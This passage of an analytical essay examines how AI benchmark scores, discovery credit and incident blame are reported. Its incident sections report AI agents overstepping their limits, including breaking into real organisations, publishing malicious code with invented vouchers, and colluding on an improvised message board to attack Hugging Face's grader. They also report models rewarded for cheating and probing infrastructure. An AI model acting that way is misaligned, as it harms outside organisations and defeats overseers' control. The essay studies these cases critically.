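Because OpenAI changed the two settings together, its scores don't show how much each contributed. Finding out would take four tests: one with neither setting, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both. Each additional part to separate doubles the number of tests. Six parts with two options each would need 64 tests, which would cost about $1.1 million even at the price of Astra's cheapest ARC-AGI-3 run. Evaluators can rarely afford to test more than a few combinations, so readers depend on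 them to describe the parts they didn't vary.

### Scores produced by more than one model

A safeguard can change which model does the work. In Fable 5, for example, a request flagged as risky may be sent to an older model. Some published scores are labeled "with fallback", which means they include the fallback model's work.

Suppose a product runs a new model on 100 tasks, but a safeguard sends 10 of them to an older model. The new model solves 72 of the other 90, and the older model solves 4 of its 10. The product scores 76%, including 4 points from the older model. If the product had refused the ten tasks, it would have scored 72%. Without the safeguard, the new model could have scored anywhere from 72% to 82%, depending on how many of those ten tasks it solved.

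A developer can make such a score much more useful by publishing how many tasks went to the older model and how many of those it solved. These counts don't fully separate the two models' contributions when the switch happens in the middle of a run, because the older model may finish work that the newer one had nearly completed.

The clearest way to measure a safeguard's effect on a score is to run the same model with and without it. Comparing the scores of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 comes close to this. If the other settings matched, the safeguard and fallback lowered the score by about 3.7 points, though some of that difference could be chance.

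OpenAI's launch table puts results from several systems under one name. In the column for Claude Fable 5.1, the 58.1% on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, includes answers from Claude Opus 5 wherever Fable 5.1 refused. Opus 5 scored 56.4% by itself, so readers can't tell how good Fable 5.1's own answers were without knowing how many Opus 5 supplied. The 30.4% on ExploitGym, a hacking test, comes from Mythos, which OpenAI describes as Fable with fewer safeguards. OpenAI gives no score for three science tests because Fable refuses most of the questions.

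OpenAI also ran Astra on ExploitBench without the safeguards of the released product, and it scored 100%. The result helps show what someone could do with the model if the safeguards failed, but a customer who asks the released version to write an exploit will get a refusal.

### A common harness or each developer's own

The main argument for a common harness is that differences between scores can't come from differences in tools. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve its games through a minimal interface. Epoch AI warns that people who customise a harness for each model may end up adjusting it until the score rises.

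Even a small change in the wording of a model's instructions makes scores harder to compare. On FrontierCode, a programming test, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions similar to those in its coding product Codex, including one to write "clean, mergeable" code. Astra scored 64.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 60.6%. OpenAI says it didn't optimise the wording for the test, but some of the 3.9-point lead may still come from the instructions.

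The case against a common harness is that it can suit some models better than others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning as they work, so a harness that discards it removes something they rely on. One model could then beat another with the common harness but lose to it with the software customers use. When OpenAI made this complaint in July, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. They also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an outdated OpenAI interface. Five weeks later, ARC Prize published Astra's scores with both harnesses, and it now plans to report both on its leaderboard.

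That seems the right decision, because the Standard score compares models using the same minimal tools, while the Provider Adapter score measures how well a model works with the features its developer built for it. OpenAI recommends the Provider Adapter score for comparing models because it matches how people use ChatGPT and Codex. That is a good reason for someone buying one of those products, and The Next Web notes that any developer can use the same features. But a company that plans to write its own harness will have a third combination of model and tools, and should test that one.

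Epoch AI similarly considers a standard harness usually sufficient for comparing models, but recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out the most that current systems can do. Even the developer's own harness may not reveal a model's full ability. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but according to The Next Web, it completed every level with a harness built by Nvidia, which did not develop the model.

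## Crediting a result to the AI, to people or to earlier work

A result can also depend on people and on earlier work, even when people announce that the AI "solved" or "discovered" something. Suppose a mathematician gives a model an open problem and collects 40 attempted proofs. She notices that the 31st is correct and announces it, and then a reader finds the same proof in a journal from 1974. The model wrote a correct proof, but the mathematician chose the problem and picked out the one correct attempt, and someone else had solved the problem decades earlier.

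To decide who deserves credit, it helps to ask who chose the problem, who did the work, who noticed that the result was right, and whether the answer already existed. These contributions often come from different sources, so saying "the AI did it" leaves some of them out.

### Ten Erdős problems that already had solutions

In October 2025, OpenAI staff credited GPT-5 with progress on the problems that Bloom lists on his website. The work began when the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney tried using ChatGPT to search the literature, according to Scientific American. He entered a problem, and ChatGPT found a paper that had already solved it. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave to work at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

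eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how the claim grew. Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references to existing solutions, and Weil deleted the post. On Bloom's site, as The Decoder explains, "open" only means that Bloom himself doesn't know of a solution.

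GPT-5 searched for the solutions, but other people had done the mathematics, in some cases long before. "Found solutions" could mean locating existing solutions or working out new ones, and "previously unsolved" led readers to assume the second, which was wrong. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had taken answers from the internet and presented them as its own. That seems unfair, because a person made the false claim that the problems had been unsolved, and Sawhney says the model's output mentioned a reference.

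Finding an overlooked solution can still be valuable. Google's Gemini found that a passing remark in a 1981 paper had solved Erdős problem 1089. Nobody, including the paper's author, had recognised the remark as a solution.

By Bloom's definition of "open", some of the problems that Epoch AI counts as unsolved may already have solutions in papers that nobody has connected to them. A model's correct proof of one of these problems is therefore not necessarily the first.

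### How mathematicians classify the AI's part

The mathematician Terence Tao started a webpage that tracks AI tools' contributions to Erdős problems. In the months after the October claim, according to Scientific American, these tools helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column. Most of the help was literature search. In many other cases, a model combined existing theorems into a new or improved solution, often in conversation with a mathematician. Human Progress quotes the article as saying that in at least two cases, a model wrote an original proof of a previously unsolved problem "with little input from a human".

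So "AI helped to solve 100 problems" and "AI solved two problems almost alone" could both be true of the same few months. Both counts are out of date now that OpenAI has released its large collection of proofs, but the same categories could apply to those proofs.

Some solutions don't fit neatly into any category. In the case of problem 367, two AI systems did essential work, but the idea came from the mathematician Wouter van Doorn. According to Tao's account, as summarised in dwohnitmok's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, van Doorn proposed a disproof, Tao used Gemini to verify an identity it depended on, and Boris Alexeev used an AI tool called Aristotle to translate the proof into Lean.

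Choosing a problem can also take more work than it seems. Erdős stated some of his problems ambiguously, and Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. Without that work, a model might prove an easy statement that Erdős didn't intend.

### Anthropic's enzyme discovery

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic named the system ART. It has a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene and a long row of repeated DNA sequences. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the discovery as autonomous, "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

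Anthropic's scientists chose the problem, at least in outline. They picked reverse transcriptases as a test case and asked Claude for "interesting new examples", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Claude decided which examples counted as interesting.

Claude also did the search. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how about 950 agents spent 21 hours collecting more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, chose 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. Anthropic estimates that this kind of analysis would take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

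*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that the transcripts show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. Human scientists then did the laboratory work and found that the repeats produce separate short RNA molecules when the virus infects a cell. That suggests the repeats do something, but nobody knows what. The experiments don't show that ART edits genes, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he suspected it could be a new gene-editing mechanism.

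Outside scientists differ on how much the humans mattered. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told reporters that these systems do "grunt work" well when experts direct them, and pointed out that the paper has six authors, four of them experienced molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thinks the change is real because an agent used its own judgment about what mattered in the data. These views are compatible, since an expert can choose a promising place to search without knowing what is there.

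Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* that had already described such an enzyme in a giant virus, along with the non-coding DNA beside it. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic acknowledges that the enzyme was known. It claims only that Claude appears to be the first to have recognised the repeats and the partner protein.

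Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes even that. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched their work. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and has studied them for four years. He says his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year ago using data from a 2022 experiment, the same data that Anthropic says Claude found by itself. He also says he had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes to Claude.

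Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude doesn't train on users' conversations and that its biology team has no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* says there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. Mestre says he can't show that it did, and he doesn't accuse the company of taking his work deliberately. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on much more human direction and earlier knowledge than "autonomous discovery" implies.

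Even if Mestre was first, Claude may not have learned anything from him, because two groups that analyse the same data can easily find the same thing. Amodei said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Dated drafts could settle who was first, but settling whether Claude had learned about the system from those drafts would require Anthropic's training records.

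The transcripts may show that Claude examined the DNA, but not why it singled out the repeats. A researcher could ask the same version of the model about these enzymes without giving it any DNA or internet access. If it described the repeats and the partner gene, it would almost certainly have learned about them in training. If it didn't, that would be only weak evidence for Anthropic's account, because models don't reliably recall everything they were trained on.

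### When a test's answers were in the training data

A model's training data can also contain the answers to a benchmark. Evaluators call this contamination, and it raises the same question of whether the model worked out an answer or had already seen it.

OpenAI launched EVMbench in February 2026 with the investment firm Paradigm. The benchmark tests whether agents can find, fix and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* presents the benchmark as a way to track emerging cyber risks. The 120 flaws in EVMbench come from 40 audits that security specialists did in 2024 and 2025.

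OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, examined the benchmark and concluded that many of the answers were probably in the models' training data. ForkLog's *Errors Found in OpenAI’s Blockchain Benchmark* explains that the leading models' training data ran until August 2025, by which time many of the audit reports were public. OpenZeppelin argues that a model which repeats a flaw from a memorised report hasn't shown that it can find flaws in unfamiliar code. It also found methodological errors in the benchmark.

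Outsiders can't be sure whether a model is remembering a reported flaw, because they can't inspect its training data and it may not remember a report that it did see. Remembering a well-known flaw can still help a customer whose code contains a copy of it. But a high score on old flaws is much weaker evidence that the model can find new ones, which are what an auditor most wants to find.

The security company BlockSec tried to avoid the problem by using newer cases. It tested agents on 22 real attacks from after mid-February 2026, and none of the agents exploited the flaws, as The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* reports. On EVMbench, the best agent had exploited 72.2% of a selected set of flaws.

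Chance can't explain a difference that large. An agent that fails all 22 cases could have a true success rate of up to about 13%, but not 72%. The new cases may simply be harder, though, so the drop doesn't measure contamination. A better method is to compare an older and a newer model on both sets of flaws. Suppose the results look like this:

| | Flaws published in 2024 | Flaws published in 2026 |
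|---|---|---|
| Model with training data up to 2023 | 40% | 30% |
| Model with training data up to 2025 | 70% | 40% |

The newer model scores 30 points higher than the older one on the 2024 flaws, which it may have seen in training, and 10 points higher on the 2026 flaws, which neither model can have seen. If better ability alone would raise scores about equally on both sets, then about 10 of the 30 points come from ability and the other 20 from memory. The difference in difficulty between the sets cancels out because each gain compares the two models on the same set.

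### What 80% of the code means

Developers also credit AI with a share of their everyday work. Anthropic says that, by its own count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* uses this figure, while The Decoder's headline is *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Different denominators could explain the gap, since merged code is only part of what a company's staff and models write.

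A model that writes 80% of the code hasn't necessarily done 80% of the useful work. Suppose a team adds ten features to a program, five written by a model and five by people. If the model uses 400 lines per feature and the people use 100, the model has written 2,000 of the 2,500 lines, which is 80% of the code but only half of the features.

Counting only merged code also leaves out the code that reviewers rejected. If Claude wrote 800 of 1,000 merged lines, its share is 80% whether it submitted 800 lines or 8,000, though reviewing 8,000 would have taken far more work.

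Review is already slowing Anthropic down. The Next Web reports that human code review has become the constraint as Claude writes more code, which Anthropic describes as an example of Amdahl's law. This law gives the overall gain in speed when only one part of a job gets faster:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the part took, and s is how many times faster that part has become. If writing code took half of a project's time and a model does it ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times faster. Even if the model wrote all the code instantly, the project would go only twice as fast, because people would still need half the original time for the rest of the work.

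Anthropic has also published figures on judgment. gentic.news reports that when Anthropic compared choices of the next step in research sessions, its best model's choice beat the human's in 51% of comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If there were no ties, 50% would mean that the two were equally good. But choosing the next step in a session is a narrower task than choosing what to study, and Anthropic still considers people better at deciding which problems matter and when to abandon an approach.

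### Does most of the work deserve most of the credit?

It is reasonable to give an AI system 90% of the credit for doing 90% of the steps when the steps are alike. A model that sorts 9,000 of 10,000 records has done 90% of the sorting, and a person would have needed nine times as long to sort those 9,000 as to sort the other 1,000.

Assigning credit by counting steps is much less convincing when the steps differ in importance. In the search that found ART, Claude's agents processed about 210 million tokens, while people contributed little more than a prompt. Claude did nearly all of the steps by any count, but most of them had no effect on the discovery. The agents could have skipped most of the 200,000 enzymes and still found ART, as long as they looked at the right one. If the prompt had named a different family of enzymes, they would probably have missed it.

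This doesn't make the prompt more important than the search. Nobody knew in advance which enzymes to skip, so searching all of them made a discovery more likely. A count of steps can't show how much either contribution mattered, and a developer can raise the AI's share by using an agent that takes more steps to do the same job.

Asking what would have happened without each contributor is more informative. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026, also reported by gentic.news, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold. These are people's impressions of their own work, but if they are right, the staff would produce a quarter as much without the model, so the model accounts for 75% of the output. If the model would produce nothing useful without the staff, the staff account for 100% of it.

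The two shares add up to 175% because three of the four units exist only when the staff and the model work together, so they count toward both shares. As with a model and its harness, any rule for dividing those three units between the staff and the model is a convention.

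## Blaming harmful behaviour on the system or on the test setup

Blame is as hard to divide as credit, because a harmful act during a test requires both a system that will do it and a setup that allows it. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up a program on a practice machine that, by mistake, holds a working password for the company's real customer database. The agent finds the password, logs in and deletes 10,000 old records to make searches faster. The company announces, correctly, that the test was "misconfigured". The records would still exist if the password hadn't been there, but the agent's behaviour also mattered, since another agent might have left the password alone.

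Someone who reports such an incident may be making any of three claims. The first is that the setup made the act possible, which the machine's settings can establish. The second is that the system chose the act when it could have done something else. Establishing this requires the transcript, and preferably runs by other models in the same position. The third is that the system would do the same in ordinary use, and establishing this requires tests under the conditions in which customers use it.

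Public accounts often conflate the claim that the system was at fault with the claim that the test setup was. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes break-ins by Anthropic's models to a "malfunction (due to misconfiguration of test environments)". A malfunction is a fault in the system and a misconfiguration is a fault in the setup, so a reader can't tell which one is to blame.

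### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

In July 2026, AISI was running seven models on two of its cyber ranges to compare the ranges. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers, which block dangerous uses. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, across 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for the code. A maintainer refused it, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

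The counts by model look like this (the nine runs for Mythos 5 and the whole row for the other models follow by subtraction):

| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

A journalist could truthfully write that two of the seven models took unsanctioned actions, that 92% of runs went as planned, or that Mythos 5 took 89% of those actions. Someone who wanted to play the incident down could add that most of the actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent, as AISI found.

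The 89% depends partly on how many runs Mythos 5 had, so it doesn't show how prone the model is to such behaviour. If Mythos 5 had made 109 of the 122 runs and Sol the other 13, both would have averaged about one action every six and a half runs. In fact, Mythos 5 averaged one action every 2.5 runs and Sol one every 17.5.

Since one agent can take many actions in pursuit of one plan, the share of runs that showed the behaviour is a fairer comparison than the number of actions. It was 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for Sol. A gap this large would occur about 2% of the time if the two models were equally prone to the behaviour and the runs were independent. But the runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts. AISI also misconfigured the prompt in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed it couldn't solve the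 task without going beyond its scope. If Mythos 5 received that prompt more often than Sol did, part of the gap is due to the prompt. Mythos 5 probably was more prone to this behaviour on this task, but the sevenfold ratio is not a reliable measure of the difference.

The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence. If AISI divided the 44 runs evenly, each model had about nine, and nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 28%, so any one of these models could be as prone to the behaviour as Mythos 5.

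### What the agents knew

A system has a good excuse for a harmful act if the test setup misled it about what it was doing. The excuse is much weaker once the system has noticed the truth.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of 141,006 reviewed test runs. The prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment. Anthropic considers the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where alignment means the match between what a model does and what people want from it.

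The test setup explains how the break-ins began better than how they continued. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked one company in four runs. In all four, it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing its malicious software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then returned to believing that it was in a simulation, partly because the year on the machines was 2026. The software ran on 15 real systems. A newer research model also broke into a company's application, but stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

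Three models given the same false information behaved in three different ways once evidence contradicted it. Anthropic warns that this wasn't a controlled comparison, because the scenarios differed and two of the models had only one such run each.

Early accounts of the Hugging Face incident were more charitable to the agents than the transcripts later supported. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the hacking test mentioned earlier, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Its agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI "didn't know it was hacking", and quoted a Hugging Face employee saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

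Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then examined about 1,300 transcripts. They delegated most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the instructions clearly limited how the agents could solve their tasks. The agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The peers were other agents, which were supposed to work separately but had improvised a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and about 700 joined the attack. A search of the transcripts found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

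OpenAI and METR agree that impossible tasks helped to cause the attack. OpenAI also cites the model's persistence and the messages from other agents, and calls the combination an "outlier scenario". They disagree somewhat about what the agents wanted. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to copy, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to find out how the grader worked. METR judged this to be the main motive of about 60% of a sample of 100 attackers, compared with roughly 30% for finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. The attack was unnecessary because the agents already had answers that OpenAI's grader would have accepted, but they wrongly believed that the grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them.

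The larger difference is that only OpenAI investigated the models' training, which it and METR had agreed was outside the scope of METR's work. OpenAI found that agents had earned rewards in training for cheating and for probing the infrastructure around them, and that both habits became more common during training runs that contributed to the main model in the attack. This is strong evidence against blaming the test alone, because the model had these habits before the test began. There had been other signs too, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several of them and failed to act.

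According to METR, about 95% of the attacking agents ran an internal OpenAI research model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. As with AISI's 89%, these shares can't be compared without knowing how many runs each model had. METR's data allow a rough comparison of the agents that came across the message board, because a search for them returned 1,074 transcripts from the internal model and 122 from Sol. If the percentages apply to the 700 attackers, about 62% of the internal model's agents in this group joined the attack, compared with about 29% of Sol's. That would make the internal model about twice as likely to join, although it supplied 19 times as many attackers. This comparison leaves out the agents that never found the board, and the two models may have had different amounts of time to work.

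### Does a faulty setup excuse the model?

People who say that a result tells us little about the model because the setup was faulty are relying on four premises:

1. The setup was not what the testers intended.
2. Without the fault, the harmful act would not have happened.
3. If the act would not have happened without the fault, the fault explains it and the model doesn't.
4. Customers won't encounter the same fault, so they needn't expect the same behaviour.

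The first premise is true of Anthropic's tests but only partly true of AISI's, where the internet access was deliberate. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) makes a version of the argument that doesn't depend on a fault in the test setup. He finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with an open connection and no filters started attacking real targets. He may be right, but anyone who expects the models to do this whenever nothing stops them already believes something about the models. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls the agents' conduct "genie behavior", which puts more of the blame on the system.

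The second premise holds for access, because an agent can't attack a company it can't reach. The premise is doubtful for the misconfigured prompts, because AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

The argument fails at its third premise. The deleted records in the opening example depended on both the password and the agent, and identifying one cause doesn't rule out the other. Running different models in the same setup is one way to see how much the model matters. In AISI's test, only two of the seven models misbehaved. If all seven had, the setup might have been enough to explain the behaviour. Even Mythos 5 stayed within bounds in 34 of its 43 runs, so the setup didn't force it to misbehave.

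The opposite comparison, which keeps the model and changes the setup, shows that the setup matters a great deal. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, of which OpenAI's models had never solved 198. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions) of a released product could reduce that rate by a factor of more than 100.

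That is the best evidence so far that ordinary use is safer than these tests, but it has gaps. OpenAI doesn't name the model or give the baseline rate, and it describes the product as ChatGPT in one place and Codex in another. It also changed the harness and the prompt together. Codex's prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds, so much of the improvement may come from that instruction. A company that writes its own harness and prompt would have to include the instruction itself. AISI hadn't told its agents to avoid deceiving people, because it hadn't been clear that a model with alignment training needed to be told.

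The fourth premise is partly right. Customers won't have the misunderstanding that Anthropic had with Irregular, but they will give agents impossible tasks and inaccurate descriptions of their own networks, and some will leave passwords unsecured. They can't use the tests to estimate how often harm will occur.

### From a test to ordinary use

A simple formula shows why the rate doesn't carry over:

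expected harmful acts = uses × o × c × m

Here o is the share of uses in which the system has an opportunity to act harmfully, c is the chance that it takes the opportunity, and m is the share of attempts that the safeguards miss. Suppose customers use a system a million times, one use in 1,000 offers an opportunity, the system takes 20% of them, and the safeguards miss 5% of its attempts. The expected number of harmful acts is 10, compared with 200 without the safeguards. If the system took only 2% of its opportunities, the expected number would be 1 with the safeguards and 20 without them.

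To measure c, a test with an open connection and no safeguards sets o and m close to 1. A hole in a test environment that was meant to be sealed mainly raises o. These differences in setup probably explain most of the gap between Anthropic's 6 runs in 141,006 (0.004%) and AISI's 10 in 122 (8.2%), which is nearly 2,000 times as high even though Mythos 5 appears in both. Most of Anthropic's runs may never have brought the model near a real target, while all of AISI's agents had a hard task and an open connection. Neither percentage is a forecast of how often customers will see this behaviour.

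OpenAI found in preliminary tests that the automatic reviewer it offers with Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it examined. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what its models did. The developers made these judgments about their own safeguards afterwards, on known cases, so they are weaker evidence about attacks that nobody has seen yet. The judgments also don't apply inside the laboratories, where researchers often switch the safeguards off. AISI points out that capable agents can cause harm there before a model is released.

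The value of c changes with the difficulty of the task, the instructions and the presence of other agents, so it isn't a fixed property of a model either. To measure it properly, evaluators would need to run several models many times on a simulated internet, where no real person can be hurt, and vary one condition at a time, such as whether the task is solvable or whether the prompt forbids attacks on outsiders. The Decoder lists similar questions that METR wants investigators to ask after an incident, including whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR couldn't run such tests on the internal model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had deactivated it and barred even its own researchers from using it.

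## Developers' own scores and independent re-runs

The same organisation usually counts, attributes and publishes a result, and outsiders seldom check its work in public. Checks range from reading the method to running a completely new test, and different kinds catch different mistakes.

### What each kind of check can catch

Suppose a developer announces that its model solved 70 of 100 tasks. Readers may have any of the following to go on:

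| What readers have | Mistakes it can reveal | Mistakes it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A bare claim | Impossible numbers | Almost everything else |
| A claim with its method | Unfair comparisons, dropped tasks, an unusual model version | A false or incomplete description |
| Published transcripts | Cheating, crashes, wrong grading | Runs that the developer left out |
| A re-grade of the same outputs | A faulty grader | Lucky or selected runs, leaked answers |
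| A re-run of the same test | Lucky or selected runs, undisclosed help | Errors in the test, leaked answers |
| A new test of the same ability | Leaked answers, errors in the first test | Whether a lower score only means harder tasks |

The checks lower in the table take more work, but they don't replace the ones above. An outsider who reruns a test and publishes only a percentage may miss cheating that the developer's transcripts would have shown.

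In January 2026, Epoch AI found errors in two of the hardest FrontierMath problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI re-graded the old answers. The other problem was misstated, so the old answers were unusable. Epoch AI re-ran every model that had scored over 10% on the corrected problem, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it.

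An outsider can also grade a developer's runs. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* includes 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI carried out and Epoch AI graded. This guards against generous marking by the developer, but the grader cannot tell whether the developer made more runs and sent only the best ones.

### Unconfirmed and refuted scores

A score is unconfirmed if nobody else has reproduced it, and refuted if someone has shown that it is wrong. Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 70 of 100 tasks, but the model solves only 40 when an outsider reruns them. If the outsider used the same model version, harness, budget and grader, the result nearly refutes the developer's score, because chance would almost never produce a 30-point gap. If the outsider used a different harness, the scores could both be right, and the developer's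 would remain unconfirmed.

To refute a score, an outsider needs to know how the developer got it. A developer who publishes no settings can answer any lower score by saying that the outsider ran the test differently. A score published without settings is therefore harder to refute than one published with them, and the fact that nobody has refuted it is weak evidence that it is correct.

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

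On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath. Earlier models had solved no more than 2%. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, took no part in the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician. Glazer believed that OpenAI had reported its result accurately, but said that Epoch AI "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model independently.

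OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the model scored about 10% on Epoch AI's own test, according to Crouse's *OpenAI's o3* (2025). With 290 problems, that score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so chance doesn't explain the gap between it and OpenAI's own score.

The two scores differ partly because OpenAI tested an earlier, pre-release version of o3. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI may also have used a more powerful harness or more compute during the test. Epoch AI's own token budget may have been tight for o3. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised that budget tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens.

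The problems differed too. Epoch AI used 290 problems and thinks OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180. If o3 solved about 45 of those 180, and the larger set included all of them, it would have scored at least 15.5% on the larger set (45 of 290) even if it failed every added problem. The change of problems could therefore explain a good part of the gap, but probably not all.

OpenAI's figure of 25.2% cannot come from a single run of 180 problems, because 45 successes would give 25.0% and 46 would give 25.6%. OpenAI must have averaged several runs or used a different number of problems, but readers can't tell which from the percentage alone.

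Epoch AI's results for a smaller model, o3-mini, also differed from OpenAI's. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch AI as giving the same possible reasons (harness, computing and problem set) and adding, "We lack full insight into their methods." Epoch AI didn't mention a change of model, which suggests that test conditions alone can produce a noticeable gap.

A model may also score well because it was trained on the answers. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned the problems, owns them and had access to most of the solutions. The Decoder reports a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on them. A re-run on the same problems can't show whether a developer kept such a promise, because a model that had memorised the answers would do well again. Epoch AI therefore planned a set of 50 problems whose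 solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive.

The April test didn't refute the December score, because the model, the problems and probably the computing had all changed. The 25.2% remains unconfirmed, and outsiders can't repeat the test without the December model. For someone deciding whether to use o3 for mathematics, though, the 10% was the more relevant figure, because it described the model they could actually get. (Both scores date from before the corrections that Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records.)

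### The same model name on ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1, an older set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows more clearly how much o3 changed, because the same organisation tested both versions on the same 100 semi-private tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024. The second score took about 172 times as much computing, and ARC Prize puts its cost at $4,560 per task, compared with $26 for the first.

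The released o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At medium effort it returned 93 of the 100 answers, and ARC Prize marked the missing seven wrong. If all seven had been right, the score would have been 60%.

ARC Prize now calls the December model "o3-preview" and has added a notice above the old post that OpenAI released a different version. Without the new name, ARC Prize would have published two different scores for "o3" on the same tasks, 76% and 41%.

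OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from o3-preview and said that customers would get less computing per question than the preview had used. It had also adapted the released model for chat and enabled it to read images. The preview had trained on 75% of the benchmark's public training tasks, while the released model hadn't trained on them directly. ARC Prize didn't test a version of the preview without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it helped.

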